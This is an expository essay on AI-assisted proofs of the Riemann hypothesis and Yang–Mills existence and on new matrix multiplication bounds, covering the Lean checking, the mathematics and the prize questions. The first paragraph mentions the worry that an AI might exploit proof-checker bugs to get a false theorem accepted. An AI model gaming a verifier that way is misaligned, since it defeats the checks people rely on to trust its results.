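Using several checkers mattered because in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner had written con-leche that summer partly for this reason. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a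 bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

One critic, J. L. Nielsen, argued that the proof was invalid because some conditions inside it are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection by rebuilding the archive and tracing its dependencies. The objection would be serious if the final statement were trivial, but the proof ends in Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A trivially true condition in the middle of a proof may be useless, but it can't make a false theorem provable.

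Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had learned from his own failed proof how strict Lean is. He believed he had proved that no 3 by 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and suggested that he write the proof in Lean. He tried, with AI agents typing most of the code, and found that he had skipped a step in his 60-page proof that he couldn't prove.

### How the proof works

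Alpöge described the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove a finite analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how many solutions an equation can have if we keep only remainders after dividing by a prime. He constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times over at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

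Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero several times over. Alpöge and Claude imitated this property with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a highly symmetric function into another function with a different group of symmetries. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, about √x links to control the primes up to x.

Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains how the chain limits the error in a weighted count of primes:

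- Use the lifts to form a large determinant, and find an upper limit for its size. The upper limit falls as the error grows, and every link in the chain makes it fall further.
- Find a lower limit for the same determinant from arithmetic. This is where most of the advanced number theory comes in.
- Compare the two. If the error were much larger than √x, the combined effect of √x links would push the upper limit below the lower one, which is impossible.

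The Landau–Siegel proof also bounded a determinant from above and below, but without a chain. The new argument bounds the error in only one direction, which is enough because a zero with real part above ½ would create a wave that oscillates in both directions and exceeds the bound at its crests. Zeros to the left of the line are also impossible, because their mirror images would lie to the right. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) places nearly all the difficulty in the estimate for primes and describes these last steps as well understood.

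### From 17 million lines to 700 pages

When Maier wrote on 23 November, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, and Alpöge admitted he had not mastered large parts of it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

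On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and is about 150 times shorter than the original when both are counted the same way. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six checkers accepted the proof a day after its release.

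Baiying Liu's paper followed within days. It is about 700 pages long, follows Sernau's arrangement and relies only on published mathematics, so no step requires the reader to consult the Lean code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped Liu with drafting, reasoning and checking. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but left one essential arithmetic bound unproved.

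So the proof now exists in a form that people could read, but specialists would need months to work through its 700 dense pages. A mistake in Liu's text would not cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked a complete proof, but it could keep readers from understanding the argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript had the same weakness.

People have already extended the method. On 29 November, nine days after the release, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently posted proofs of the hypothesis for the zeta functions of two large families of number fields. Both proofs use the same strategy of theta lifts and determinants but carry it out differently. These papers suggest that a few people with AI models can reuse a method long before most specialists understand it, contrary to Fukui's argument that "methods only travel through minds" and that an idea nobody understands can't help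 with the next problem. But both problems were closely related to the original, and Alpöge had expected his method to work on them. Applying it to an unexpected problem would probably take the kind of understanding that William Thurston had in mind.

### Theorems that lost their "if"

Kit Yates estimates that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Maier estimates that thousands of published results assume it. Schoenfeld's limit is one of them, and two others need the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

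In the 1770s Euler collected 65 "convenient" numbers, the largest of which is 1,848, and used them to find large primes. Suppose D is convenient and an odd number above 1 can be written as x² + Dy² in exactly one way, with no common factor between x and Dy. Then that number is a prime or a power of a prime. Euler used this to show that 18,518,809, which is 197² + 1,848 × 100², is prime. In 1973 Peter Weinberger showed that Euler's list is complete if the generalized hypothesis holds, so we now know that the list is complete. The October theorem about Landau–Siegel zeros had already reduced the question to a finite calculation.

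The other is a stronger form of Linnik's theorem, which limits how far we have to search for a prime that leaves a given remainder when divided by q. In 2015 Youness Lamzouri, Xiannan Li and Kannan Soundararajan showed that, under the generalized hypothesis, the search never has to go past (φ(q) log q)² when q is above 3. Here φ(q) is the number of possible remainders that share no factor with q. For q = 1,000, φ(q) is 400 and the limit is about 7.6 million. The older limit of q⁵, which holds without the hypothesis for large enough q, would be 10¹⁵.

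Many theorems that assume "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" need it for more functions than Alpöge's proof covers. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats after 6 digits and that of 1/17 after 16, each one less than the prime. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that this happens for infinitely many primes, about 37% of them. Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture in 1967 by assuming the hypothesis for number fields that contain roots such as the cube root of 10. Most of those fields are outside both families covered on 29 November, so Hooley's theorem still depends on an unproved assumption.

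The proof also leaves some famous questions about primes open, including Adrien-Marie Legendre's conjecture that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares. Near 10²⁴, consecutive squares are about 2 × 10¹² apart, but the best result from the Riemann hypothesis guarantees a prime only in an interval about 5 × 10¹³ long.

### Testing primes and keeping secrets

The most useful conditional theorem was probably Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes. To test an odd number n, we choose a base a, raise it to the largest odd number that divides n − 1, and find the remainder after dividing by n. We then keep squaring the remainder and dividing by n to get the next one. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, the sequence of remainders either starts at 1 or reaches n − 1 before it reaches 1. Take n = 561 and a = 2. Since 560 = 16 × 35, we start with 2³⁵, which leaves remainder 263. Squaring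 gives 166, then 67, then 1. The sequence reached 1 without passing through 560, so 561 is not prime.

Some bases fail to expose a composite number. Miller showed that, under the generalized hypothesis, some small base always works, and Eric Bach later proved that, under the same hypothesis, we never need to go beyond 2(log n)². For a number of 100 digits, that means about 106,000 bases. The October theorem would have had the kind of consequence Radziwiłł meant, by making a weaker form of Miller's result unconditional, with (log n)⁸ in place of (log n)², apart from constants. For the same number, that is nearly 8 × 10¹⁸ bases. Nobody would try that many, but theorists would still call the test efficient because its running time grows like a fixed power of the number of digits.

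People who needed primes were already using a test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. In 1980 Michael Rabin proved that at least three quarters of all possible bases expose any given composite number, so a composite passes the test for 40 randomly chosen bases with a probability below 1 in 10²⁴. Theorists still wanted an efficient test with no chance of error, and Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002, also without the hypothesis. The November proof makes Miller's version rigorous after 50 years. Its running time grows roughly like the fourth power of the number of digits, compared with the sixth power for the best versions of the 2002 test, so it is faster in theory, but most software will go on picking random bases.

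In 1997 four mathematicians proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but their proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Harald Helfgott proved the same result without that assumption in 2013.

The proof does not affect encryption. RSA is secure as long as nobody can quickly find the two primes that were multiplied to make a public number, and the Riemann hypothesis describes how many primes there are, not which ones divide a given number. Attackers also never needed a proof, because any code-breaking method that works if the hypothesis is true would have worked in 2025, and someone could have tried it then. The people who make keys didn't need the hypothesis either to know that large primes are plentiful. About one in 710 numbers of the usual size is prime, and mathematicians proved that kind of estimate in 1896.

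### Zeros and energy levels

Physicists have a different interest in the zeros. In 1972 the number theorist Hugh Montgomery was studying the distances between them. He assumed the Riemann hypothesis and measured distance so that the average gap was 1. His calculations suggested that the chance of finding another zero at distance u from a given one is proportional to

1 − (sin πu/πu)²

If the zeros were scattered independently, the chance would be the same at every distance. Montgomery's formula gives only about 3% of the average at distance 0.1 and 59% at distance 0.5, so the zeros tend not to be close together.

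Over tea at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Montgomery mentioned the formula to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it. The energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei are too complicated to calculate directly, so in the 1950s Eugene Wigner had modelled them with large matrices of random numbers. Each matrix has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, which represent the energies. Dyson had found the same formula for the distances between eigenvalues in one important type of random matrix. In the 1980s Andrew Odlyzko computed large numbers of zeros very far up the line, and their spacing matched the formula closely.

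The November proof doesn't explain this match, because the hypothesis puts the zeros on a line but doesn't determine the gaps between them. It would still hold if they were evenly spaced. Montgomery assumed the hypothesis and proved his formula only for a restricted set of averages. That partial theorem is now unconditional, but proving the general formula requires further ideas.

A different proof might have explained more. Mathematicians attribute to David Hilbert and George Pólya the old idea that the zeros might be the energy levels of some physical or mathematical system. Energies in quantum mechanics are always real numbers, so if the height t of every zero came from such a system, t would be real and the hypothesis would follow. A proof that constructed such a system would have given physicists a new object to study. The proof that Liu describes instead limits an error in counting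 primes and concludes that zeros off the line can't exist.

The match is weaker evidence of a link with physics than it may appear, because the same spacing turns up in many systems with little in common. One is the arrival times of buses in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where drivers avoided running close behind one another. But number theorists have gained from the match. In 1998 Jonathan Keating and Nina Snaith used random matrices to predict the average size of high powers of the zeta function along the line. Their formula gave the constants 42 and 24,024 in two cases where number theorists had reached the same numbers in other ways. So far the ideas have mostly gone from physics to number theory.

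### Fifty years of the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced this once before, with Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and looked at the smallest one. This map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken found a list of almost 1,500 arrangements of countries such that the smallest map would have to contain at least one. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that it couldn't contain any of them.

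In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof. He argued that people believed a crucial step because of a computer's output, much as they believe an experimental result, so accepting the theorem meant changing what counted as a proof. He was right that the evidence was partly empirical, but so is the evidence for any long proof that most people accept on the word of others. Careful readers can also miss errors. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

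Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof, gave up, and published their own in 1997. Theirs requires checking 633 arrangements and still needs a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. People then had to trust only a small kernel that also checks other proofs, instead of programs written for this one theorem. Fukui describes how the question then changed from whether a computation can be trusted to whether the formal statement means what it should.

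After 50 years the four-colour theorem still has no proof that a person could check by hand. The theorem had some consequences inside mathematics. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to settle a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a broad generalization of the four-colour problem. The tools used to check the proof probably mattered more. Gonthier later used the techniques he had developed for Coq in a formal proof of the odd order theorem, a major result about symmetry, which his team finished in 2012. That work helped persuade mathematicians that a computer could check deep theorems, and by November 2026 few of them doubted a proof that Lean had checked.

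The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should matter sooner than the proof of the four-colour theorem did, because far more theorems depend on the hypothesis and its proof looks easier to shorten. Most of the proof's length comes from combining general theories, not from working through separate cases. The list of arrangements for the four-colour theorem shrank by a little more than half in 20 years, while Sernau's Lean proof was 150 times shorter than the original after five days. But a shorter formal proof can still be hard for people to follow, and 700 pages of Liu's mathematics are harder to read than a list of maps.

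### The undecided prize

When the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote its prize rules, it did not foresee a proof that everyone trusts and hardly anyone understands. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the $1 million (Forshaw, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026). On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the hypothesis the most classical and compelling of its seven challenges. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) summarised the institute's position that formal verification alone does not meet the rules, because mathematicians also have to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

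Under the existing rules, the two-year wait begins only when a solution appears in a suitable publication. Even if a journal had printed a proof in December 2026, the institute could not have considered it before December 2028. Fukui argues that such rules date from a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and that they are outdated for problems with an agreed formal statement. He is right about correctness, since two more years would add almost nothing to what the checkers established in a day. But the institute can reasonably want its prize to reward a proof that people have learned from, and the wait still serves that purpose.

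Credit may be harder to settle than timing. The rules let the institute recognise earlier work on which a solution crucially depends and recommend including its author in the award, as theHigherGeometer noted when the question arose over Navier–Stokes. Alpöge released the proof but credits Claude with important parts of it, including the length of the chain. Sernau's team shortened the proof, and Liu wrote it out. If Liu's paper is the first to appear in a journal, the institute will have to decide whether "the solution" is Liu's readable version or the computer-checked proof.

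## Quantum Yang–Mills theory: proving what physicists already used

Mathematicians proved hundreds of theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Physicists stated no such assumption when they calculated with quantum Yang–Mills theory, although nobody had proved that the theory made mathematical sense. They have used it since the 1970s to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces, and the results agree well with experiments. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the mass gap, is still open.

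### A field that acts on itself

Yang–Mills theory is a gauge theory, like electromagnetism, so its field relates conventions at neighbouring points. In electromagnetism the convention is an angle, like the position of a clock hand. Turning the hand by 30° and then 50° gives the same result as turning it by 50° and then 30°. In Yang–Mills theory a larger group of symmetries replaces these turns, as Jaffe and Witten explain in the official description of the prize problem, and the order matters. Similarly, if you give a book a quarter turn about a vertical axis and then another about a left-to-right axis, it ends up in a different position than if you make the same turns in the reverse order.

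The strength F of the field is

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + g(A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ)

Here A is the field that compares the conventions, μ and ν are directions in space and time, and g is the strength of the force. In electromagnetism the term in brackets is zero because the order makes no difference. In Yang–Mills theory it usually isn't zero, so the field acts on itself. Two beams of light cross almost without disturbing each other, but gluons, the carriers of the strong force, push and pull on one another. Pure Yang–Mills theory describes the field without matter. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, has eight kinds of gluon and adds quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

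When Yang presented the theory at Princeton in February 1954, Wolfgang Pauli asked what mass the new particles had, and Yang couldn't answer. The equations seemed to require charged particles with no mass, which nobody had observed. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), Pauli had worked out something similar but chose not to publish it because of this problem. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful.

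In the 1960s physicists found that the Higgs field could give mass to the carriers of the weak force. Gluons, by contrast, have no mass, but nobody can isolate a gluon or a quark. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that pulling a quark away from an antiquark builds up energy in the gluon field between them, as in a stretched string, until there is enough to create a new quark and antiquark. The result is two composite particles and no free quark.

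### Calculating without a proof

In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that the strong force gets weaker at short distances, a property known as asymptotic freedom. This made calculation possible, because physicists could write an answer as a series in powers of the force's strength and keep the first few terms. In collisions at 91 GeV, the strength is about 0.118, and its first three powers are 0.118, 0.014 and 0.0016. At 1 GeV, close to the energy of a proton at rest, the strength is about 0.5 and the powers are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the omitted terms may matter as much as the first few.

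For such cases physicists use a method that Kenneth Wilson proposed in 1974:

- Replace space and time with a four-dimensional grid, or lattice. On each link between neighbouring points, put a symmetry that says how to compare the conventions at its two ends.
- Combine the four links around each small square. The result measures curvature, as carrying a direction around a triangle does on a sphere.
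- Treat time like a fourth direction of space, and give each arrangement of links a probability that falls as the total curvature rises.
- Have a computer pick many arrangements at random with these probabilities, and average the quantity of interest.

A grid with 64 points along each side has about 67 million links. For the strong force, each link needs eight numbers, so one arrangement consists of about 537 million numbers. Because this total is finite, none of the infinities that complicate quantum field theory can appear.

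Physicists calculate a particle's mass from how quickly its signal fades with time. The signal from a particle of mass m shrinks in proportion to e^(−mt), in suitable units, so a heavier particle's signal fades faster. With a grid spacing of 0.1 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ m), a proton's signal keeps about 62% of its strength at each step.

In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues used this method to calculate the average mass of the proton and neutron. They used the measured masses of three other particles to set the quark masses and the scale of the grid. They got 936 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 33 MeV, compared with a measured value of 939 MeV. The masses of the three quarks in a proton add up to only about 9 MeV, or 1% of the total. The other 99% comes mainly from the motion of the quarks and the energy of the gluon field. The physicist Nathaniel Craig uses the proton as his example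 of how much physics a series cannot describe, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). So physicists had explained where most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from 18 years before anyone proved that the theory existed.

The mathematician Sourav Chatterjee notes in his slides, *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, that physicists make surprisingly accurate predictions "without really understanding what these objects are". They have worked this way before. In the late 1920s Paul Dirac introduced a "function" that is zero everywhere except at one point but has an area of 1 under it, which is impossible for an ordinary function. Laurent Schwartz gave it a rigorous definition in the 1940s. The physicists' answers didn't change, but mathematicians gained a theory that they still use to study differential equations.

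Physicists don't have to wait for rigour because they can also catch mistakes by comparing their calculations with experiments. If the lattice method had been unsound, Dürr and colleagues would probably have calculated the wrong mass for the proton or one of the other particles they studied. But experiments can test a theory only down to the smallest distances they reach, so they can't show that its equations still make sense at every smaller distance.

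### What it means for the theory to exist

Physicists usually repeat a calculation on finer and finer grids and estimate where the answers are heading. Suppose we get 1.0144, 1.0081 and 1.0036 with spacings of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06 femtometres. The excess over 1 is the square of the spacing, so the answer without a grid should be 1. This assumes that the answers do approach a limit and that nothing unexpected happens at finer spacings. To prove that the theory exists, one has to prove that there is a limit as the spacing shrinks to zero and the grid grows to fill infinite space. The limit also has to satisfy certain axioms:

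- It must look the same in every direction, although each grid looks the same only after quarter turns.
- It must be possible to turn the fourth direction back into time and obtain a quantum theory in which no probability is negative.
- That theory must have a state of lowest energy, the vacuum, that looks the same from everywhere.

These axioms are not enough to identify the theory, because a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy them too. Jaffe and Witten therefore also asked for agreement with asymptotic freedom at short distances.

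The limit can exist but describe particles that don't interact. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof that this happens in four dimensions when the grid is removed from φ⁴, a simpler theory that resembles the theory of the Higgs field. Whether Yang–Mills theory exists was therefore a real question, even though asymptotic freedom gave physicists good reason to expect that it does.

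Asymptotic freedom helps with a proof because the force gets weaker as the grid gets finer, but it weakens very slowly. For the gluons of the strong force, g², which measures the force's strength, is about 1 at a grid spacing of 0.1 femtometres. Making the grid a billion times finer reduces g² only to about a quarter. A proof has to control the errors over an unlimited number of refinements.

In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed a way to do this. He grouped the points of a fine grid into blocks, averaged the field over each block to get a coarser grid, worked out how the force had to change to keep the physics the same, and then repeated the process. He made substantial progress for a finite box of space but never completed the construction in four dimensions. OpenAI's model built on his work and, according to DoNews, extended it to infinite space.

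### The mass gap

Proving that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists would not settle the second half of the prize problem, which is to prove that the theory has a mass gap. In a theory with a mass gap, every state other than the vacuum has at least a certain amount of energy above the vacuum, because even the lightest particle has mass. The quantum theory of light without matter is mathematically sound but has no such minimum, because a photon can have as little energy as we like. A photon of an FM radio signal has less than one five-millionth of the energy of a photon of green light, and photons of longer waves have even less.

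Computer calculations indicate that pure Yang–Mills theory with the gluons of the strong force has such a gap. Its lightest particle would be a glueball, a clump of gluons with a mass of about 1.7 GeV, nearly twice that of a proton. In the 1970s mathematicians proved that the gap exists on sufficiently coarse grids. The hard part is to prove that it doesn't shrink to zero as the grid gets finer. A proof would explain how a field with massless carriers can produce only particles with mass, which is close to the question Pauli asked Yang in 1954.

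Not all mathematicians find this question attractive. After a lecture by Chatterjee in October 2025, Knill wrote in *Yang-Mills and the foundations of QFT* (2025) that he was still not convinced the mass gap was a good problem, and that the talk could have been given 40 years earlier. By Gowers's standard, it is a good problem if solving it requires a method that also works elsewhere. The lack of progress Knill complained about suggests that it might require such a method.

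### What OpenAI's model proved

OpenAI dates its model's proof for pure Yang–Mills theory to 9 September, the day after the company announced its Navier–Stokes result. A proof for QCD followed on 18 September. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Lean version for pure Yang–Mills theory was ready on 16 October and that the written material runs to 1,147 pages.

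The largest part of the announcement concerns "completions" of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. The Standard Model by itself probably can't be defined once the grid is removed, because electromagnetism gets stronger at short distances. Its strength rises from about 1/137 in everyday conditions to about 1/128 at 91 GeV, and at extremely short distances it would grow without limit. One way to avoid this is to make electromagnetism part of a larger Yang–Mills theory whose force weakens at short distances. DoNews describes OpenAI's result as the simplest such unified theory that includes all the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles. No experiment has found evidence for a unified theory of this kind.

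Only the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory has been through a full outside review. Lean accepted it, and the reviewers concluded that it constructs the right theory. Antipov's *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026) reports that the proof leaves open whether the limit in infinite space is unique. Larger and larger pieces of cold iron, for example, may end up magnetised in different directions depending on what we do at their edges. Similarly, the proof guarantees at least one Yang–Mills theory in infinite space, but different ways of enlarging a finite box might lead to different theories.

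### The Gross committee

OpenAI announced the proof without publishing it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds". It announced two other results that day, on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and on a hardness assumption in computer science, and kept only the physics material private.

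Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for asymptotic freedom, chaired the committee for physics. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, a blog post by a former physicist, notes that Gross is not known for this kind of mathematics and suggests that OpenAI wanted the approval of a pillar of the field. But Jaffe has worked for decades on putting such theories on a rigorous footing, and Douglas had been following progress on this problem for 20 years. (This is the Jaffe who had argued with Thurston over honest labelling.)

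The committee's job was to understand the proof, check it, explain it, find out which earlier work it used, and decide when to release it. In its second statement, on 3 November, the committee reported that it was comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones, and promised regular updates and a full day's notice before any release (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). It gave that notice on 9 November and put the Lean proof online the next day, with part of the material still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

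In the fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

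Mathlib already had a vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis, but quantum Yang–Mills theory had no such definition. Experts had to decide what a proof should show before they could tell whether this one showed it. 4gravitons had expected this problem, and thought Yang–Mills existence was partly a social question of persuading people that a particular approach was sufficient.

OpenAI had released its Navier–Stokes proof without such a committee, which gives a rough comparison:

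| Step | Navier–Stokes with a force | Pure Yang–Mills theory |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a proof | 5 September | 9 September |
| Lean proof finished | within a day | 16 October |
| Announcement | 8 September | 26 October |
| Lean proof public | 8 September | 10 November |
| Written proof public | 8 September | by 25 November |

The committee therefore held the Lean proof for 15 days after the announcement and some of the other material for 30. That is short compared with the months people may need to understand the proof, but it delayed other mathematicians. Lei and Ren could start on their readable version of the Navier–Stokes proof in September because they had the manuscript, but nobody outside the committee could do the same for Yang–Mills theory during the hold. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem with AI and had put their unfinished work online, could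 not yet compare it with OpenAI's.

Douglas and colleagues argued that it is better to release a proof together with an account of what it establishes, and they compared their delay to the few days that preprint servers hold papers. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so for two weeks people knew the claim but could not check it. The committee could have done the same checks with the proof in public. It partly conceded the point on 25 November by releasing everything else it had, marked as unassessed, including the material on QCD and the Standard Model. It wrote that a group should not set the rules for its own delays, and that physicists should discuss the policy openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then it will not hold anything back. It has also offered to review work on the problem by other people, who remain free to publish whenever they like.

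The experiment has so far done little to show how significant the proof is. The committee has judged whether the proof is correct and gives fair credit, but has not tried to judge how much it matters to physics. Its members needed OpenAI's model Astra to study the code, and they said their own understanding was still incomplete. They would find it hard to tell which of the proof's ideas are new, let alone which physicists could use.

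### Was there anything left to learn?

The proof confirms what most physicists already assumed. 4gravitons explains that they rely on well-tested approximations and simulations, and that few people had worked on whether the theory exists because the problem seemed too hard and not very urgent. Even a proof that the theory did not exist would not have invalidated the calculation of the proton's mass, which used grids with a spacing well above zero. Gravity probably changes the physics at around 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the limit of zero spacing involves distances at which nobody expects the theory to apply. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes equations stop describing water before a blowup would occur.

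The physicist Christoph Schiller was more hostile. *How to destroy AI credibility with the Yang-Mills millennium problem* (Schiller, 2026) treated the announcement as a press release that could lower an AI company's value. The criticism had some merit, because when OpenAI announced the result, its formal theorem was not yet strong enough to support the claim, and nobody outside a small group could have found that out. The criticism is now much weaker for pure Yang–Mills theory, because the proof passed the stronger tests. It still applies to the announcement's broader headline claims about QCD and the Standard Model, which the committee had not assessed a month later.

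The case for the proof's usefulness is stronger where approximations disagree. 4gravitons mentions controversial corner cases, in which physicists might want a rigorous proof to convince sceptics and could not have had one until now. Theories with more kinds of quark are a good example. Nature has six kinds, and asymptotic freedom holds for up to 16. With 12 light kinds, groups using lattice calculations have reached opposite conclusions about whether the force keeps growing with distance, as in QCD, or levels off. The signal is weak, so each group can attribute the disagreement to the other's grids. A theorem could settle the question, but only if it described how the theory behaves at long distances, which a proof of existence alone does not do.

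Other calculations fail for reasons the proof doesn't address. In matter as dense as the core of a neutron star, the weights in Wilson's method are no longer all positive, so a computer can't treat them as probabilities. It has to add up enormous numbers of terms that nearly cancel. If one part in a thousand survives the cancellation, it takes about a million samples just to make the random error as small as the answer. This problem occurs on every grid, whether or not the theory has a continuum limit.

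### A definition that physicists could compute with

Craig's own work may reach physicists sooner. He is a visiting scientist at OpenAI and, like Gross, a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. In October he proposed a way to put the whole Standard Model on a grid, which he described in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*.

The weak force is hard to put on a grid because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and a grid tends to add particles of the wrong handedness. On a grid we replace a rate of change with a difference between neighbouring points, so a particle's momentum p enters the equations as sin(pa)/a, where a is the spacing. This is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but also at p = π/a. Each direction therefore doubles the number of particles, giving 16 copies in four dimensions, half with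 the wrong handedness. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to keep only the left-handed ones, but for more than 25 years nobody knew how to fix a remaining phase, a kind of angle, consistently for the full Standard Model. Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

Craig's proposal gives physicists a method they could try on a computer, at least in simple cases, and they could find out within a few years whether it is practical. It doesn't show that the Standard Model has a limit as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, so it is a weaker result than an existence proof.

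The existence proof would need to lead to something similar before we could say it had changed physics. One convincing sign would be a glueball mass calculated from the construction, with guaranteed upper and lower bounds. Today's figure of 1.7 GeV depends on extrapolating from a few grids. Guaranteed bounds would require explicit numbers for how fast the results approach their limit, which an existence theorem need not supply. They would also require a proof of the mass gap. The prize requires only a proof that the gap is above zero, but physicists would want a figure close to the one they already have.

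An answer for the theory with 12 kinds of quark would be even better evidence, because physicists don't yet agree on what it is. Somebody would first have to understand the construction well enough to adapt it. To build that understanding, the committee plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings, first for its extended group and eventually for other physicists and mathematicians.

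## Matrix multiplication and hardness assumptions: when a theorem about speed speeds nothing up

Physicists may wait years to get a usable number from the Yang–Mills proof, and the new methods of calculation that AI systems produced in October 2026 are unlikely to save much time on any problem small enough to fit in a computer. The systems proved that several common calculations take fewer steps than anyone thought. One of these was matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time of AI models. The results mattered to theorists because many had built on the assumption that some of these calculations were as slow as they seemed.

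### Seven multiplications instead of eight

To multiply two square tables of numbers, or matrices, we combine every row of the first with every column of the second. If the first row of the first matrix is 1, 2 and the first column of the second is 5, 7, the first entry of the answer is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. A 2 by 2 answer has four entries that take two multiplications each, or eight in all. An n by n answer has n² entries that take n multiplications each, or n³ in all.

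According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices requires eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. His formulas multiply sums of entries so that the unwanted terms cancel. The same trick is easier to see with two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di. Their product needs ac − bd and ad + bc, which take four multiplications to compute directly. Since ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, the three products ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d) are enough.

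Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. We can cut each large matrix into four blocks, use Strassen's formulas on the blocks, and repeat this for each of the seven smaller products. Every time n doubles, the work increases by a factor of about 7 instead of 8, so it grows like n^2.81, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound to 2.376. François Le Gall of Nagoya University told Quanta Magazine (2024) that later improvements were "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". In August 2026 Google DeepMind set a record of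 2.371177.

### Exactly 9/4

OpenAI's October release lowered the limit to 9/4, or 2.25. Its 13-page argument showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. At the end of the month Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit construction that starts from a trick for multiplying polynomials:

- Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_{c+1}. We multiply it instead by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on.
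- Multiply the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and add them up. The terms in the middle cancel, which leaves AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}. If c is large enough, these two parts don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and find the other products by subtraction.
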